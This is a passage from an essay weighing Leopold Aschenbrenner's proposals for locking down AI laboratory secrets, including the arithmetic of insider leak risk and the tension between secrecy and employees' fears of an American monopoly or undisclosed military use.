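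Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens at a given laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough. He wanted the government to help protect these secrets through isolated data centres, intensive vetting, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He argued that even if this slowed research to 90 per cent of its speed, keeping the results as a national advantage was better than losing everything to theft. A company might refuse to slow down alone, so he thought all of them had to accept the rules. He also argued that leaks would matter even if the United States stayed ahead, because a lead of one or two months leaves no room for safety, whereas one or two years might.

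The arithmetic supports him on restricting access. Cutting 3,000 people to 50 reduces the chance of a leak from 95 to 5 per cent if *p*, each person's chance of leaking, stays at 0.001. If the restrictions made each remaining person ten times more likely to leak, the risk would still be only about 40 per cent. Resentment would have to raise *p* about sixtyfold to cancel the benefit. But a leak from the remaining 50 would probably do more damage, because they would know the most.

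His forecast is harder to assess. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and warned that they would otherwise leak the key breakthroughs to China within one or two years. The three-month gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public American ones is consistent with his warning, but distillation and independent discovery could explain it equally well. If rivals can catch up without an insider, locking down the laboratories would delay them less than he hoped, with the same drawbacks.

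A more serious objection is that Aschenbrenner's purpose would confirm the fears of an employee who already worries about an American monopoly. He wanted to protect what he called the most powerful weapon America had ever built, and thought that even a few months' lead could bring a decisive military advantage. Restricting people's freedom to leave would also rule out resignation, the lawful protest that Coxon used in September. An employee who can neither quit nor speak has a stronger case that no lawful means are left.

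Fear of a monopoly also motivates some people who want more secrecy. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) he argued for security clearances and government-audited data centres because China might otherwise gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". He would reserve these measures for the most dangerous models and leave low-risk ones unregulated. This would limit the number of people living under suspicion, but those people would work on the models that an insider might want to leak.

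A developer can ease the conflict by protecting its technology without hiding from staff how it is used. Staff can know which military contracts their employer has signed, what limits those contracts contain and who checks them without having a copy of the weights. Requiring two people to approve copying a file makes a leak harder without giving anyone a new reason to fear the owner, but a secret agreement with the armed forces may make many people more afraid. Keeping the two kinds of secrecy separate would be hardest in a government project, where officials could classify the plans for using the model along with the model itself.
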